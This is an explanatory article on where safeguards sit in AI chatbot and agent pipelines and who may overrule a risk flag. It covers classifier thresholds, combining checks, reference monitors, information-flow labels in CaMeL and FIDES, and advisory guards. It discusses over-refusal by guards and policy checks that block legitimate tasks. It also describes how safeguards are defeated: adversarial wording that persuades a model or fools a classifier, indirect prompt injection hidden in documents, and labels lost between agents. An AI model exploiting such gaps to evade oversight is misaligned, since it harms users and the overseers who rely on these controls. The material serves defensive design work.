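# Where Safeguards Sit in AI Pipelines and Who May Overrule a Risk Flag

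## How a guarded AI pipeline works and how a risk flag gets lost

A company's public chatbot is usually a chain of programs that includes a language model. Small classifiers scan the user's message for signs of harm. Rules determine which model answers and under what instructions. The system may search for documents before the language model writes a reply, and further checks examine that reply before the user gets it. Engineers call the protective parts safeguards or guardrails, and the whole chain a pipeline. Because the steps work from different information, they can produce conflicting results. For example, a classifier may mark a message as dangerous, and the language model may then treat it as ordinary. Whoever builds the product has to decide in advance how to handle these conflicts.

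The *generating model* is the language model that writes the answer or, in a system that can act, chooses the action. An *upstream flag* is a risk signal from an earlier step, and a *gate* is a point where a decision stops, diverts or releases a request or an answer. A flag is *binding* if it changes what happens regardless of what the generating model would have decided. It is *advisory* if it only informs the generating model, which may follow or ignore it.

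### One message through the pipeline

A user might ask a pharmacy's chatbot how many paracetamol tablets would be too many. The user could be a parent checking a dose or someone thinking of suicide, and the wording doesn't show which.

The message first reaches an input classifier, typically a much smaller model than the one that will write the answer. The classifier sees only the user's message and sometimes the earlier conversation. The prompts in *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025), a study of guard models that read retrieved documents, show the usual arrangement, in which the input guard receives a list of unsafe categories and the user's message, then returns "safe" or "unsafe" with any categories that apply. A block at this stage can keep the whole answer from the user. When an input check intervenes on Bedrock, Amazon's service for hosted models, the service returns the customer's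 preset message to the user and discards the model inference, according to AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*. However, the classifier must judge the request without seeing the answer, which is where any harm would be.

A router then picks the model or the instructions. No harm has happened yet at this stage, and the system can do more than stop or continue. In *SAFESHIELD* (Zhou, Sentis and Choudhary, 2026), a safety system for small language models, the router compares the message with stored examples of what users want. If the match suggests a risk of self-harm, the router can add the detected intent to the generating model's instructions. Other systems switch to a different model. Anthropic's developer guide *Refusals and fallback* describes a *fallback*, in which another Claude model, in some categories a less capable one, receives a request that a safety classifier has declined.

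In the next step, retrieval, the system searches its documents and finds, say, the leaflet from the paracetamol packet. The results indicate how well the available material supports an answer, but they also add a new risk, because a third party may have planted instructions in a document. NVIDIA's *Guardrails Sequence Diagrams* shows a set of checks between the search and the prompt, which can filter or alter the retrieved text before the model reads it. A system can also *abstain*, meaning it declines to answer because support or confidence is too low. SAFESHIELD instead withholds the passages when the match is weak, and the model answers without them.

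The generating model receives the message, conversation, instructions, documents, and any flag that the designers chose to pass along. It can refuse, ask what the user needs, or give the safe dose together with a helpline number. How much of the answer anyone else can block while the model writes depends on whether the text streams to the user as it is generated. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* describes both arrangements for the OpenAI models on its Azure cloud. With streaming, the user receives finished segments until the filter detects something, so the filter can block only the rest. Without streaming, a filtered answer normally never reaches the user. Anthropic's classifiers can also stop an answer midway, and the company tells developers to discard the fragment, but the user may already have read it.

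An output check runs after the answer is finished and before it is delivered, so it is the first step that can judge the complete answer rather than a prediction of it. It usually receives the question too, as in the output prompt in *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?*. It can block the answer, replace it or mask private details. This is early enough for plain text, but it may be too late for an *agent*, a model that uses tools such as email or a database, because blocking the final message does not recall an email the agent has already sent. Microsoft therefore lets customers of its Foundry service check agents at four points: the user's input, the tool call the agent proposes, the content the tool returns, and the final output.

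After an answer is delivered, the log is the only step left. It can no longer prevent harm from that answer, but it can hold the entire history, including what the user asked next, and people can use it to suspend an account, warn a person or repair a classifier. Microsoft runs a separate abuse-monitoring process alongside its filters. SAFESHIELD's log records the rule, the evidence consulted and the outcome for each decision, including decisions to let a request continue. A pipeline that leaves out a step still makes that step's decision by default. As Zhou and colleagues observe, a system without an admission check in effect admits every request, and one without a release check releases every answer.

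### Detecting, deciding and enforcing

The word "safeguard" covers three jobs. Detection produces a score or a label. A decision turns that result into a course of action, such as refusing, rerouting or asking a person. Enforcement makes the rest of the pipeline follow the decision. AWS sells detection by itself. The service described in its *Use the InvokeGuardrailChecks API in your application* returns a number between 0 and 1 for each kind of risk and does nothing further. The developer chooses the cut-off and writes the code that blocks, retries or sends the case to a reviewer. If a bug in that code drops the result, the user still gets the answer even though the detector worked correctly.

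The cut-off is the classifier's *threshold*. Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix* explains it with a spam filter, which gives each email a probability of being spam and moves those above the threshold to a separate folder. The *detection rate* is the share of harmful cases that the check flags, and the *false alarm rate* is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates, as teaching notes from EPFL, the technical university in Lausanne, point out. Raising the detection rate while keeping the false alarm rate the same requires a better classifier.

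A developer may deliberately accept many false alarms. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of requests that the classifier catches even though they are very likely harmless, so that it misses fewer dangerous ones. Anthropic launched its Claude Fable 5 model with a margin that covered almost all biology questions, and later retrained the classifier to narrow it.

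Both rates measure only detection. A classifier can flag 99% of harmful requests without protecting anyone if the rest of the system still answers them. Some checks may return "review" instead of a yes or no, and Yang (2026) notes in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* that counting this as a catch depends on having a human reviewer to take the case.

### Three ways to lose a flag

The generating model may receive the flag and answer as if it had not. It then *overrules* the flag, which is possible only if the flag is advisory. In the pharmacy example, the router's note about self-harm is one more piece of text for the model to weigh, alongside the user's question, the leaflet and the shop's instructions to be helpful. The model may infer, perhaps correctly, that the user is a worried parent and give the figure. Even then, the flag is lost in the sense that it had no effect on the answer.

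A later check or a person may *clear* the flag, which means removing it after a second look. Many pipelines are designed to allow this. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) describes a chain of three filters in which each can block a request, allow it, or *escalate* it to the next, which needs more computation but is better at judging doubtful cases. A later check can wrongly clear a flag when it has less information than the earlier one, for instance when it reads the final answer without the conversation that made the request alarming. A flag can also be overridden within a single step if another rule takes precedence. SAFESHIELD's input check admits any message that matches a list of harmless patterns, even if its other detectors raise a warning.

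A risk flag can also get lost when the system records it but nothing acts on it. In the "annotate" setting in Microsoft's *Guardrail annotations (classic)*, a response can carry the values "detected: true, filtered: false". AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* gives an example in which the filter detects violence, the action is "NONE", and the finding appears only in the technical trace. Google Cloud's *Configure floor settings* describes an "Inspect only" mode with the same effect. Such modes are useful because operators can count false alarms on real traffic before they start refusing customers. But a trial setting may be left in place, or one team may wrongly assume that another team's code reads the trace.

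Sometimes no check raises a flag in the first place, which users cannot distinguish from a flag that was raised and then lost. In Microsoft's Foundry, an agent's guardrail fully replaces the guardrail of the model it runs on. If a company sets violence detection on the model but gives the agent a guardrail that does not cover tool calls, nothing scans those calls.

### Two checks on 100,000 requests

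How much a second check should be able to do depends partly on how rare harmful requests are and how often the checks are wrong. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 requests are harmful, and that each of two checks catches 90% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. One check alone catches 90 harmful requests and flags 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones. Only about one flag in twelve is correct, because there are so many more harmless requests that even a 1% error rate produces more false flags than correct ones.

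With two checks, the outcome depends on the rule that combines them. Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) describe the rules used in medicine in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*. Under "believe the positive", either check may block a request. If the checks err independently, both miss a harmful request with probability 0.1 × 0.1, so the pair catches 99 of the 100 harmful requests. At least one check wrongly flags a harmless request with probability 1 − 0.99 × 0.99, or 1.99%, which produces about 1,988 false alarms. Under "believe the negative", a request stays blocked only if both checks flag it, so the second check may clear a request that the first flagged. The pair then catches 81 of the 100 harmful requests (0.9 × 0.9), and false alarms fall to about 10.

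Compared with a single check, letting either of two checks block a request stops 9 more harmful requests and about 989 more harmless ones. Letting the second check clear the first check's flags has the opposite effect, allowing through 9 more harmful requests and about 989 more harmless ones. Which rule is better depends on the harm, so requests for help building a weapon call for a different rule than requests for rude jokes.

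The rules also differ in how many requests the second check must read. If it can only clear flags, it reads just the 1,089 flagged requests, so it can be slow and expensive to run, but it cannot catch the 10 harmful requests that the first check missed. If either check can block a request, the second must also read the other 98,911. A compromise used in medicine, called "believe the extreme", runs the second test only when the first is indeterminate.

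All these figures assume that checks fail independently, but real checks do not. Some requests are hard for any detector, and Yang notes that this difficulty alone can make separately built components fail on the same cases. Shared origins add to the problem. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that an input that fools a model also fools a judge model from the same provider. Two checks that read the same short message also lack the same context.

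Safety engineers speak of a common cause. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws on the Large Hadron Collider, separates the probability that a shared cause defeats both barriers, q_cc, from the probabilities q₁ and q₂ that each fails for reasons of its own. Both then fail with probability

q_cc + (1 − q_cc) × q₁ × q₂.

Suppose 5 of the 100 harmful requests are in a language that neither check was trained on, so both checks miss them. If each check still detects 90% of harmful requests overall, it also misses about 5 of the other 95, and the two checks will both miss the same one of those about 0.3 times on average. Together the checks miss about 5.3 harmful requests, nearly all because of the unfamiliar language, compared with 1 if their misses were independent.

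That corresponds to a correlation of a little under 0.5 between the checks' verdicts on harmful requests. Fanshawe and colleagues calculate that two tests with 90% detection and a correlation of exactly 0.5 catch 94.5% when either can raise the alarm, compared with 99% if the tests were uncorrelated. The table applies their formulas to the whole example and assumes the same correlation among harmless requests.

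| Rule | Correlation between checks | Harmful requests caught, of 100 | False alarms, of 99,900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check | – | 90 | 999 |
| Either may block | 0 | 99 | 1,988 |
| Either may block | 0.5 | 94.5 | 1,494 |
| Second may clear the first | 0 | 81 | 10 |
| Second may clear the first | 0.5 | 85.5 | 504 |

Correlation makes both rules perform more like a single check. Of the 10 harmful requests that one check misses, the other now catches 4.5 instead of 9. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* describes the general pattern, in which the second of two positively dependent tests detects fewer of the cases the first missed and more of those it caught. A second check that can clear the first one's flags therefore releases fewer harmful requests by mistake. It also clears far fewer harmless requests, because it repeats about half of the first check's false alarms.

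*Bayesian Estimation of Combined Accuracy for Tests with Verification Bias* gives two limits that hold however the checks depend on each other. Under "believe the positive", the false alarm rate cannot exceed the sum of the two checks' false alarm rates, which here means at most 1,998 falsely flagged requests. Under "believe the negative", the detection rate cannot fall below the sum of the two checks' detection rates minus one, which here means at least 80 detected requests.

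The same arithmetic applies when the generating model may ignore a flag, because the model then acts as a second check that can clear it. However, the model's detection rate in that role may be unmeasured, and the user whose request raised the flag is also writing to the model.

Designers disagree about who should be able to overrule a risk flag. Some think the flag should be binding, so that the generating model cannot ignore it. Others think it should be advisory, because the generating model has the fullest context and can weigh the warning against the rest of the conversation. A third group would leave the decision to a separate, later check, which has more information than the classifier that raised the flag and, unlike the generating model, did not write the answer under review.

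## The case for flags that the generating model cannot overrule

The argument for binding flags is that an adversary may have written some of the text the generating model reads. If the flag is only advisory, the adversary can supply reasons to disregard it, such as that the request is for research or that someone has already approved it. The model may reject these reasons most of the time, but the adversary can keep trying new wording. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026), which compares AI agents with operating systems, concludes that untrusted data can override a rule written in the prompt no matter how carefully the rule is worded or the model is trained.

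A gate outside the model can use ordinary program code to withhold the answer whenever the flag is set. No sentence in the prompt can change that, because the code does not take the prompt as input. This argument holds even if the classifier's judgement is no better than the generating model's, since it only requires that an attacker cannot use the prompt to change how the decision is enforced.

### The reference monitor

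A version of this problem arose in computer security in 1972. The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and some of them could write and run their own programs on it. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported the advice of an expert panel, which assumed that a legitimate user might be malicious. The study's central idea was the *reference monitor*, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what that program's user may do.

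Anderson set three requirements for the monitor. It must be tamper-proof. The system must always invoke it, and any program allowed to skip it becomes part of the security mechanism and must meet the same standard. The monitor must also be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

A Honeywell system of the time failed on all counts. Its hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, but suspended that check while most of the operating system was running, including when it was working on a user's behalf. Treating the operating system as the monitor did not help, because it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, too many to analyse, and testers had already broken into it.

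Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) lists *complete mediation* as a design principle, meaning that the system must check every access to every object for authority. The principle covers recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal operation. Under it, designers should be wary of reusing the result of an earlier check, because the authority may have changed since. Saltzer and Schroeder also argued that protection mechanisms in particular should be small, because someone has to inspect the code line by line to find flaws that open unwanted access paths. Normal use doesn't reveal these flaws, since ordinary users don't try such paths.

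### How a classifier measures up

Suppose a company puts a classifier in front of its language model and makes the flag binding. Whether the classifier always runs depends on how engineers connect the parts, and they can get this right. *Causality Laundering* (2026) describes an enforcement layer that is the only connection between an agent and its tools, so every tool call must go through it. Deployed systems can fall short, as with the Foundry agent whose guardrail does not cover tool calls. A chatbot would also fall short if it classified only a user's first message and applied that verdict to the next ten.

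Tamper-proofing is harder to judge. The layer in *Causality Laundering* runs in a separate process from the language model, so the agent cannot edit its rules. A company can isolate a classifier in the same way, but the classifier has to read the text it is judging, and some wording will mislead it. *Ring-0 by Default* argues that placing a language-model monitor outside the generating model is necessary but not sufficient, because the monitor still receives text that the agent controls. An adversary who finds wording that the classifier scores as harmless gets the same result as one who switches it off.

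A learned classifier fails the requirement that people can verify it. Its behaviour comes from a very large set of numbers fixed in training, and nobody has a formal definition of "harmful" to check them against. Developers can find errors by testing it, but they can't show that none remain. Anderson made the same complaint about "tiger teams", which tested computers by trying to break into them. If a team failed to break in, the only safe conclusion was that the system's security was unknown.

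Engineers can, however, verify the part that enforces the flag. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) proves that a monitor keeps an agent's actions within a written contract whatever the language model proposes. The proof does assume that every action passes through the monitor and that the system describes each action to it correctly. *Tether* (2026), a monitor for agents that work in a computer terminal, compiles its verified policy directly into the program that runs. *Tether* notes that many production agents instead use a second language model to review proposed commands. That reviewer is as hard to verify as any other learned classifier. The case for binding flags is therefore strong on enforcement, because a small piece of code can guarantee that a flagged request stops, but that code cannot guarantee that the classifier flagged the right requests.

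### The one-way rule

When several steps can raise a flag, the pipeline needs a way to combine their signals. Under the one-way rule, downstream steps may raise a request's risk level but not lower it:

new level = max(old level, new signal).

Setting the risk level to the highest signal from any step extends "believe the positive" from two checks to any number. An attacker who wants a low risk level has to get a low signal from every step. If the last step could overrule the others, the attacker would only have to mislead that step.

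The idea is old. Saltzer and Schroeder mention a system called ADEPT that labelled its output with the highest classification of any data it had encountered while running. *Causality Laundering* applies the same rule with only two levels, so a denial from any of its four layers is final.

In the pharmacy example, suppose that level 0 means ordinary, 1 means sensitive, and 2 means that the system must withhold the answer.

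| Step | What it finds | New signal | Level afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input classifier | A question about too many tablets | 1 | 1 |
| Router | No match with examples of self-harm | 0 | 1 |
| Check on retrieved text | A passage about overdoses in the leaflet | 2 | 2 |
| Output check | The safe dose and a helpline number | 0 | 2 |

The system withholds the answer, even though the only step that processed the complete answer detected no problem with it. If the level applies to the whole conversation, the user's next question also starts at level 2, even if it is about opening hours.

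Longer chains make this worse. If each step wrongly raises the level of 1% of harmless requests, and the errors are independent, four steps raise it for 3.9% of harmless requests, 20 steps for 18% and 100 steps for 63%. Correlated errors slow the rise, but the rule never lowers a level once a step has raised it.

Security researchers call the spread of sensitivity labels through a system *label creep*. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) simulated it in teams of agents that pass information to each other and remember it. Some tool calls brought in sensitive data, and every agent exposed to that data took on its label. The paper measured the share of tool calls that brought in sensitive data or ran under its label.

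In tasks of 20 tool calls, four of them sensitive, routing messages through a central agent put about 5 percentage points more of the calls in the sensitive state than connecting agents directly. Assigning the sensitive tools to particular agents limited the spread, as did using more agents, although the number of connections to monitor could then grow with the square of the number of agents. No arrangement prevented label creep entirely. The simulation used no language model and assumed that any exposure passes on the label, so labels might spread more slowly in a system with more precise tracking.

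Labels can also outlast a task. *Flowsh* (2026), a command shell for agents, stores a single label for each file and keeps it across sessions.

At some point, an authorised step has to lower the level. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes two established ways to do this with labelled data. *Declassification* permits the release of specified sensitive information, and *endorsement* lets the system treat selected untrusted data as trusted for a defined purpose. The permission can be very narrow. *Agent libOS* (2026) describes a release that is valid once, for a particular actor, recipient and payload. These exceptions are compatible with the one-way rule as long as the generating model cannot grant them to itself.

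### Labels on data in CaMeL and FIDES

Two research systems from 2025, CaMeL from Google DeepMind and FIDES from Microsoft, apply these ideas to agents. Both defend against *indirect prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or document that the agent will read. Each system labels data by its source, and ordinary code checks the labels before the agent acts, without trying to recognise malicious text. People can verify this kind of flag in a way that they cannot verify a classifier's, because it depends on where the text came from and not on a judgement about its content.

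CaMeL divides the work between two language models. Suppose a user asks for a summary of meeting notes to be sent to a colleague. A privileged model, which sees the request but never the notes, writes a short Python program that fetches the notes, has them summarised and sends the result to the colleague. A quarantined model, which has no access to tools, writes the summary. A special interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and checks a policy at every tool call. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a policy that stops the agent from emailing private data to anyone not authorised to read it. Instructions hidden in the notes could spoil the summary, but they could not add a step to the program, because the privileged model wrote it without seeing the notes.

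*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) introduces FIDES, a system that attaches two labels to data. An integrity label marks the data as trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label lists who may read it. Combined data keeps the restrictions of all its sources. Anything derived from both trusted and untrusted data is untrusted. If one document is open to Ann, Ben and Cy and another to Ben, Cy and Dee, a text based on both is open only to Ben and Cy. This applies the one-way rule to labels that do not fit on a single scale. Before each tool call, the system can check that no untrusted data influenced a consequential action and that everyone who would receive the data may read it. If the check fails, the call does not run.

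FIDES limits label creep by storing untrusted tool results in variables, which the planning model can pass to other tools without reading. If the planning model opens a variable, the whole conversation becomes untrusted and the agent can do less from then on. Instead of opening the variable, the agent can have a quarantined model answer a yes-or-no question about the hidden text. A policy may permit use of that answer because one bit gives an attacker little room for instructions.

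Both systems treat user input as trusted, so a dangerous request from the user would carry a trusted label. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), which builds on FIDES, states that jailbreaks are outside the scope of both systems. A public chatbot would still need a classifier for harmful requests.

### Security and completed tasks

Most tests of these systems use AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack environments, plus attacks hidden in the data. In tests with GPT-4o, Costa and colleagues counted 152 successful attacks against an ordinary agent. FIDES allowed 21 with its policy checks switched off and none with them on. Hiding untrusted text from the planning model stopped most of the attacks, and enforcing the policy checks stopped the rest.

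The checks also blocked legitimate work. Costa and colleagues report these completion rates when no attack was under way:

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Many of the banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy is designed to prevent. In the travel tasks, the policy permits many tools even after the agent has read untrusted text, so it did not reduce the ordinary agent's performance. FIDES performed worse on these tasks because GPT-4o handled the variables badly. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

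Later tests of CaMeL by other researchers show a similar pattern. In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but it completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. The paper's own system, which lets the model keep planning as results arrive, completed 59 of the tasks and let 4 attacks through.

In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) isolated the effect of CaMeL's policy checks by running the banking tasks with and without them, on two language models. Without the checks, CaMeL completed 67% of task runs with one model and 71% with the other. With them, it completed 37.5% with both. Each figure is based on only 16 tasks repeated three times, so the margins of error exceed 20 percentage points. The checks blocked every attack in the runs that finished, but few attacks had succeeded without them. Only 1 of 240 succeeded with one model and 4 of 382 with the other.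 On this benchmark, CaMeL's division of work between two language models provided most of the security, while the policy checks greatly reduced the number of tasks completed.

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested that division alone, with no policies set, in systems where one agent delegates work to others. Across five language models, the average share of successful attacks fell from 12.9% to 0.2%. Completion of a separate set of professional tasks fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

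The benefit varied just as much between models. Without CaMeL, 36.1% of attacks succeeded against GPT-4.1, 1.5% against Fable 5 and none against GPT-5.5. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding that companies using only the strongest models no longer need CaMeL, because the benchmark's attacks do not adapt to the model. In larger tests, adaptive attackers have succeeded against every frontier model tested.

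All the attacks that still worked against CaMeL crossed from one agent to another. Each agent tracked its own untrusted data, but the label was lost when it passed text to another agent, a failure of complete mediation. The receiving agent then treated the text as a trusted instruction. A version that keeps the labels attached between agents stopped every attack, but its completion rate on the professional tasks was 3.2 percentage points lower than ordinary CaMeL's.

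Garby and colleagues found gaps inside CaMeL too, such as a loop for retrying failed programs that runs outside the label tracking. They built an agent called Randori on an interpreter whose security properties they proved in the proof-checking system Lean. With enforcement always on, Randori completed 75% of the banking runs with GPT-5.2, comparable to CaMeL without its checks. Part of this result comes from endorsement, which lets the planning model state in its program that a task needs to rely on certain untrusted data. When the researchers removed this option, completion fell from 75% to 62.5% with one model and from 64.6% to 54.2% with another.

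Randori therefore allows a language model to lower a label, an apparent exception to the one-way rule. The model decides this before reading any outside data, so an attacker has had no chance to influence it. Attacks still succeeded in two of 1,296 attacked runs. In both, the user had asked the agent to make a payment according to a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents.

*Language-Based Agent Control* (2026), another successor, tries to preserve more of the agent's usefulness by letting a model use tools freely until it reads untrusted data, and restricting it only from then on. Its policies still reduced completion on the Slack tasks from 15 of 21 to 8, compared with 7 for CaMeL, according to Garby and colleagues. The paper argues that many of these tasks require flows of data that no secure policy would allow, in which case better engineering cannot recover them without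 some form of clearance. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts both CaMeL and FIDES to agents that operate a computer screen. The overhead in tokens (the units of text a model processes) was 1.88 times for the CaMeL version and 29.6 times for the FIDES version, which sends the full history to the planning model again at every step.

### Fixed rules over a model's verdict

A developer can apply the one-way rule in a much simpler system. *Post-LLM guardrail with hard-rule overrides*, a recipe that the workflow-software company Temporal last updated in August 2026, moderates user posts. A language model classifies each post as "safe", "review" or "block" and explains why. Ordinary code then searches the post for email addresses, phone numbers and banned keywords. If the code finds any, it changes the verdict to "block" regardless of what the model decided. It cannot make a verdict more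 lenient.

In Temporal's worked example, a post praises a product and invites readers to write to an email address for a special deal. The model classifies the post as safe and describes it as promotional but harmless, but a rule then blocks it under the privacy policy. The final verdict includes the rule's name and the model's classification and reasoning, so a reviewer can see that the two results differed and why.

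People can read and test code like this in full, unlike a learned classifier. But fixed rules are crude. This one would block a shop from posting its own support address, and it would miss contact details in a format its patterns do not cover, leaving the model's verdict in place. Such rules suit prohibitions that a pattern can express, but they cannot settle cases like the paracetamol question.

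### When the flag is wrong

The main objection to binding flags is that they make every classifier error final. When harmful requests are rare, most flags can be false alarms, and a binding flag stops the generating model from answering even requests it correctly recognises as harmless. *Kairos* (2026) explains that better rules cannot fully solve the problem because whether an action is authorised often depends on intentions that nobody can specify in advance. A monitor that can only release or refuse must therefore lean towards refusing legitimate work or letting attacks through.

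Defenders of binding flags reply that the generating model must be unable to lift a flag, but the flag need not lead to a refusal. Kairos holds an agent's action in a staging area and later either executes or rejects it. If it rejects the action, it notifies the agent, so that the agent does not continue as though the action had happened. This works well for an email that can wait a few minutes, but less well for a chatbot user who expects an immediate answer.

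A person can also clear the flag. Kolluri and colleagues' agent, Prudentia, gives the planning model the labels and policies that apply and lets it send the user a request to endorse untrusted data. Only the user can grant the request. If an email contains a list of ten tasks, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten separate actions.

Kolluri and colleagues also argue that benchmarks exaggerate how much binding labels hinder agents. In a benchmark, an undefended agent acts without asking, whereas products such as GitHub Copilot ask the user before consequential actions. The researchers therefore counted only the tasks an agent finished without needing approval. With OpenAI's o3-mini, an ordinary agent that had to ask before every consequential action completed 24.3% of tasks this way. Adding label checks, so that it asked only when a check failed, raised the figure to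 35.5%. FIDES reached 50.1% and Prudentia 59.1%.

By this measure, binding labels let an agent do more on its own, because the code can identify actions that need no approval. The argument is persuasive for companies that would otherwise require a person's approval, but if a company would have let the agent act freely, its agent completes fewer tasks, with no saved approvals to make up for it.

The reply also depends on the quality of the approvals. Kolluri and colleagues assumed that people would stop harmful actions, but acknowledged that frequent prompts lead people to approve without careful thought. Formal verification does not prevent mistaken approvals. *Agenra* (2026), an agent authorisation system with a verified core, checks that an approval exists and that the agent uses it only as permitted. It does not check the reviewer's judgement, so the monitor will let through a harmful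 action that the reviewer approves by mistake.

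## The case for showing the flag to the model and letting it decide

A pipeline can give the flag to the generating model as advice instead of making it binding. The reason to do this is that the model usually has more context than the classifier. In the pharmacy example, a note about possible self-harm could lead the model to ask who the tablets are for.

Letting the generating model decide works only if it judges flagged requests better than the classifier did and still acts on that judgement when a user argues with it.

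### How Guardian-as-an-Advisor works

Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) built a system on this principle in *Guardian-as-an-Advisor*. They object to hard gates because a guard and the model behind it may follow different rules. For example, a company might allow its creative assistant to write a love scene, while a guard trained to be cautious blocks the request.

A guard model called GuardAdvisor reads the user's message and returns a label with a short explanation. If it flags nothing, the message goes to the generating model unchanged. If it labels the message harmful, the system adds the explanation to the message, and the generating model responds to both. The guard can also attach notes to harmless messages, for example to point out many typos or a request for live weather data that the model cannot look up.

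The table compares this with a hard gate. Here x is the user's message, g the guard, c its label, e its explanation, f the generating model and y the answer. The sign ‖ joins two pieces of text.

| | Hard gate | Advisory flag |
|---|---|---|
| The guard returns | c = g(x) | (c, e) = g(x) |
| No concern | y = f(x) | y = f(x) |
| Risk found | y = Reject(c) | y = f([Risk = c; Explanation = e] ‖ x) |

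Reject(c) is a fixed refusal. In the advisory version, f writes every answer.

Huang and colleagues compared GuardAdvisor with other guards on 8,774 prompts:

| Guard | Harmless prompts accepted | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-Guard-3 | 57.1% | 96.1% |
| Llama-Guard-4 | 64.4% | 94.2% |
| WildGuard | 91.7% | 89.1% |
| Granite Guardian | 92.1% | 89.1% |
| GPT-4o | 95.4% | 87.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 96.3% | 80.1% |
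| GuardAdvisor | 95.1% | 86.0% |

As a hard gate, Llama-Guard-3 would have refused 43% of the harmless prompts in this test, which shows why a company might not want every flag to be binding. However, the comparison measures only the guards, not what happens after a flag, so a company could connect GuardAdvisor to a hard gate and get the same detection and false alarm rates.

GuardAdvisor's training also made it flag fewer prompts. After the first stage, it accepted 69% of harmless prompts and caught 98% of harmful ones. Further training on more varied harmless prompts raised the first figure to a final 95% and lowered the second to 86%. This is a slightly odd choice for an advisor, because if the generating model can safely ignore a mistaken flag, false alarms do little harm and the more sensitive version looks preferable.

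The system added little delay. With generating models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, it increased response time by 2.3% to 2.7% when 0.1% of messages were harmful, and by 8.3% to 10.1% when 10% were. The delay grows because each flagged message requires a second round of generation. False alarms and notes about typos also trigger a second round, so the delay on real traffic also depends on how often they occur. Huang and colleagues suggest starting the guard and the generating model at the same time, then abandoning the first draft if the guard flags the message.

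### Effects on the final answers

Huang and colleagues tested whether the advice improved answers by having a language model judge GPT-4o-mini's replies with and without it. On prompts containing typos and similar noise, the judge preferred the reply written with GuardAdvisor's note in 63% of cases and the one without it in 34%. On prompts that tested whether GPT-4o-mini was honest about its limits, the split was 69% to 28%.

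Notes from other models helped less. On noisy prompts, the judge preferred replies written without GPT-4o's notes to replies written with them, by 59% to 39%. GPT-4o was slightly more accurate than GuardAdvisor as a guard, so an accurate flag does not guarantee useful advice.

All the prompts in this comparison were harmless. The test of the guards included jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, but Huang and colleagues did not measure the final answers to jailbreaks or other harmful requests. So the experiments don't show how often the generating model gives a harmful answer despite a warning. Huang and colleagues also say their method reduces unnecessary refusals, but they did not count refusals in the final answers. They give two worked examples, a creative-writing request and a factual question about reproductive health.

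For safety, the paper offers a proof in place of a measurement. Let β be the highest probability that the model answers unsafely after the guard has labelled a request harmful. Then, for any request,

risk with advice ≤ risk with a hard gate + β × (probability that the guard labels the request harmful).

If the system forces the model to refuse after every harmful label, β is zero and the two designs are equally safe, but the flag is then binding. Without that constraint, the difference in safety depends on β, which Huang and colleagues did not measure. They argue that β should be very small because a specific explanation makes a refusal more likely.

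A company could estimate β by running flagged requests through its own system and counting the unsafe answers. By the paper's formula, it would need about 18,400 flagged requests to be 95% confident that the true rate is at most one percentage point above the measured rate. Even then, the estimate would apply only to requests like those in the sample, and attackers can write different ones.

The paper also proves that adding an explanation to a label cannot make compliance worse if the model makes the best possible use of both. Real models may not meet that condition. GPT-4o-mini's replies got worse when it received GPT-4o's notes, even though the notes gave it extra information about noisy prompts.

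### Advice backed by a fixed output rule

*Enmo Safety* (Khan, Kumar K. S. and colleagues, 2026) combines advisory and binding flags. Developed at Intel, it is about 200 lines of Python that a company can put around a language model it cannot retrain.

Enmo searches the user's message and any attached document for patterns that suggest harm, a jailbreak or planted instructions. It combines the findings into a risk score from 0 to 4. Harmless phrases such as "kill a process" lower the score unless there are signs of a jailbreak. Enmo then adds guidance on the detected risks to the model's instructions. It also wraps outside documents in tags and tells the model to treat them as data, a technique called *spotlighting*.

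After the model replies, Enmo applies a fixed rule. If the risk score is high and the reply looks like instructions, with numbered steps, code or quantities, Enmo replaces it with a short refusal and a safe alternative. The model cannot overrule this rule, although it can ignore the guidance.

Khan and colleagues tested one version of Enmo on six models with 225 attack prompts. The table shows the share of prompts that led to an unsafe result.

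| Model | Without Enmo | With Enmo |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.0% | 0.9% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| MAI Code 1.1 Flash | 12.9% | 7.1% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 4.9% | 3.6% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 4.0% | 4.9% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 10.2% | 3.6% |

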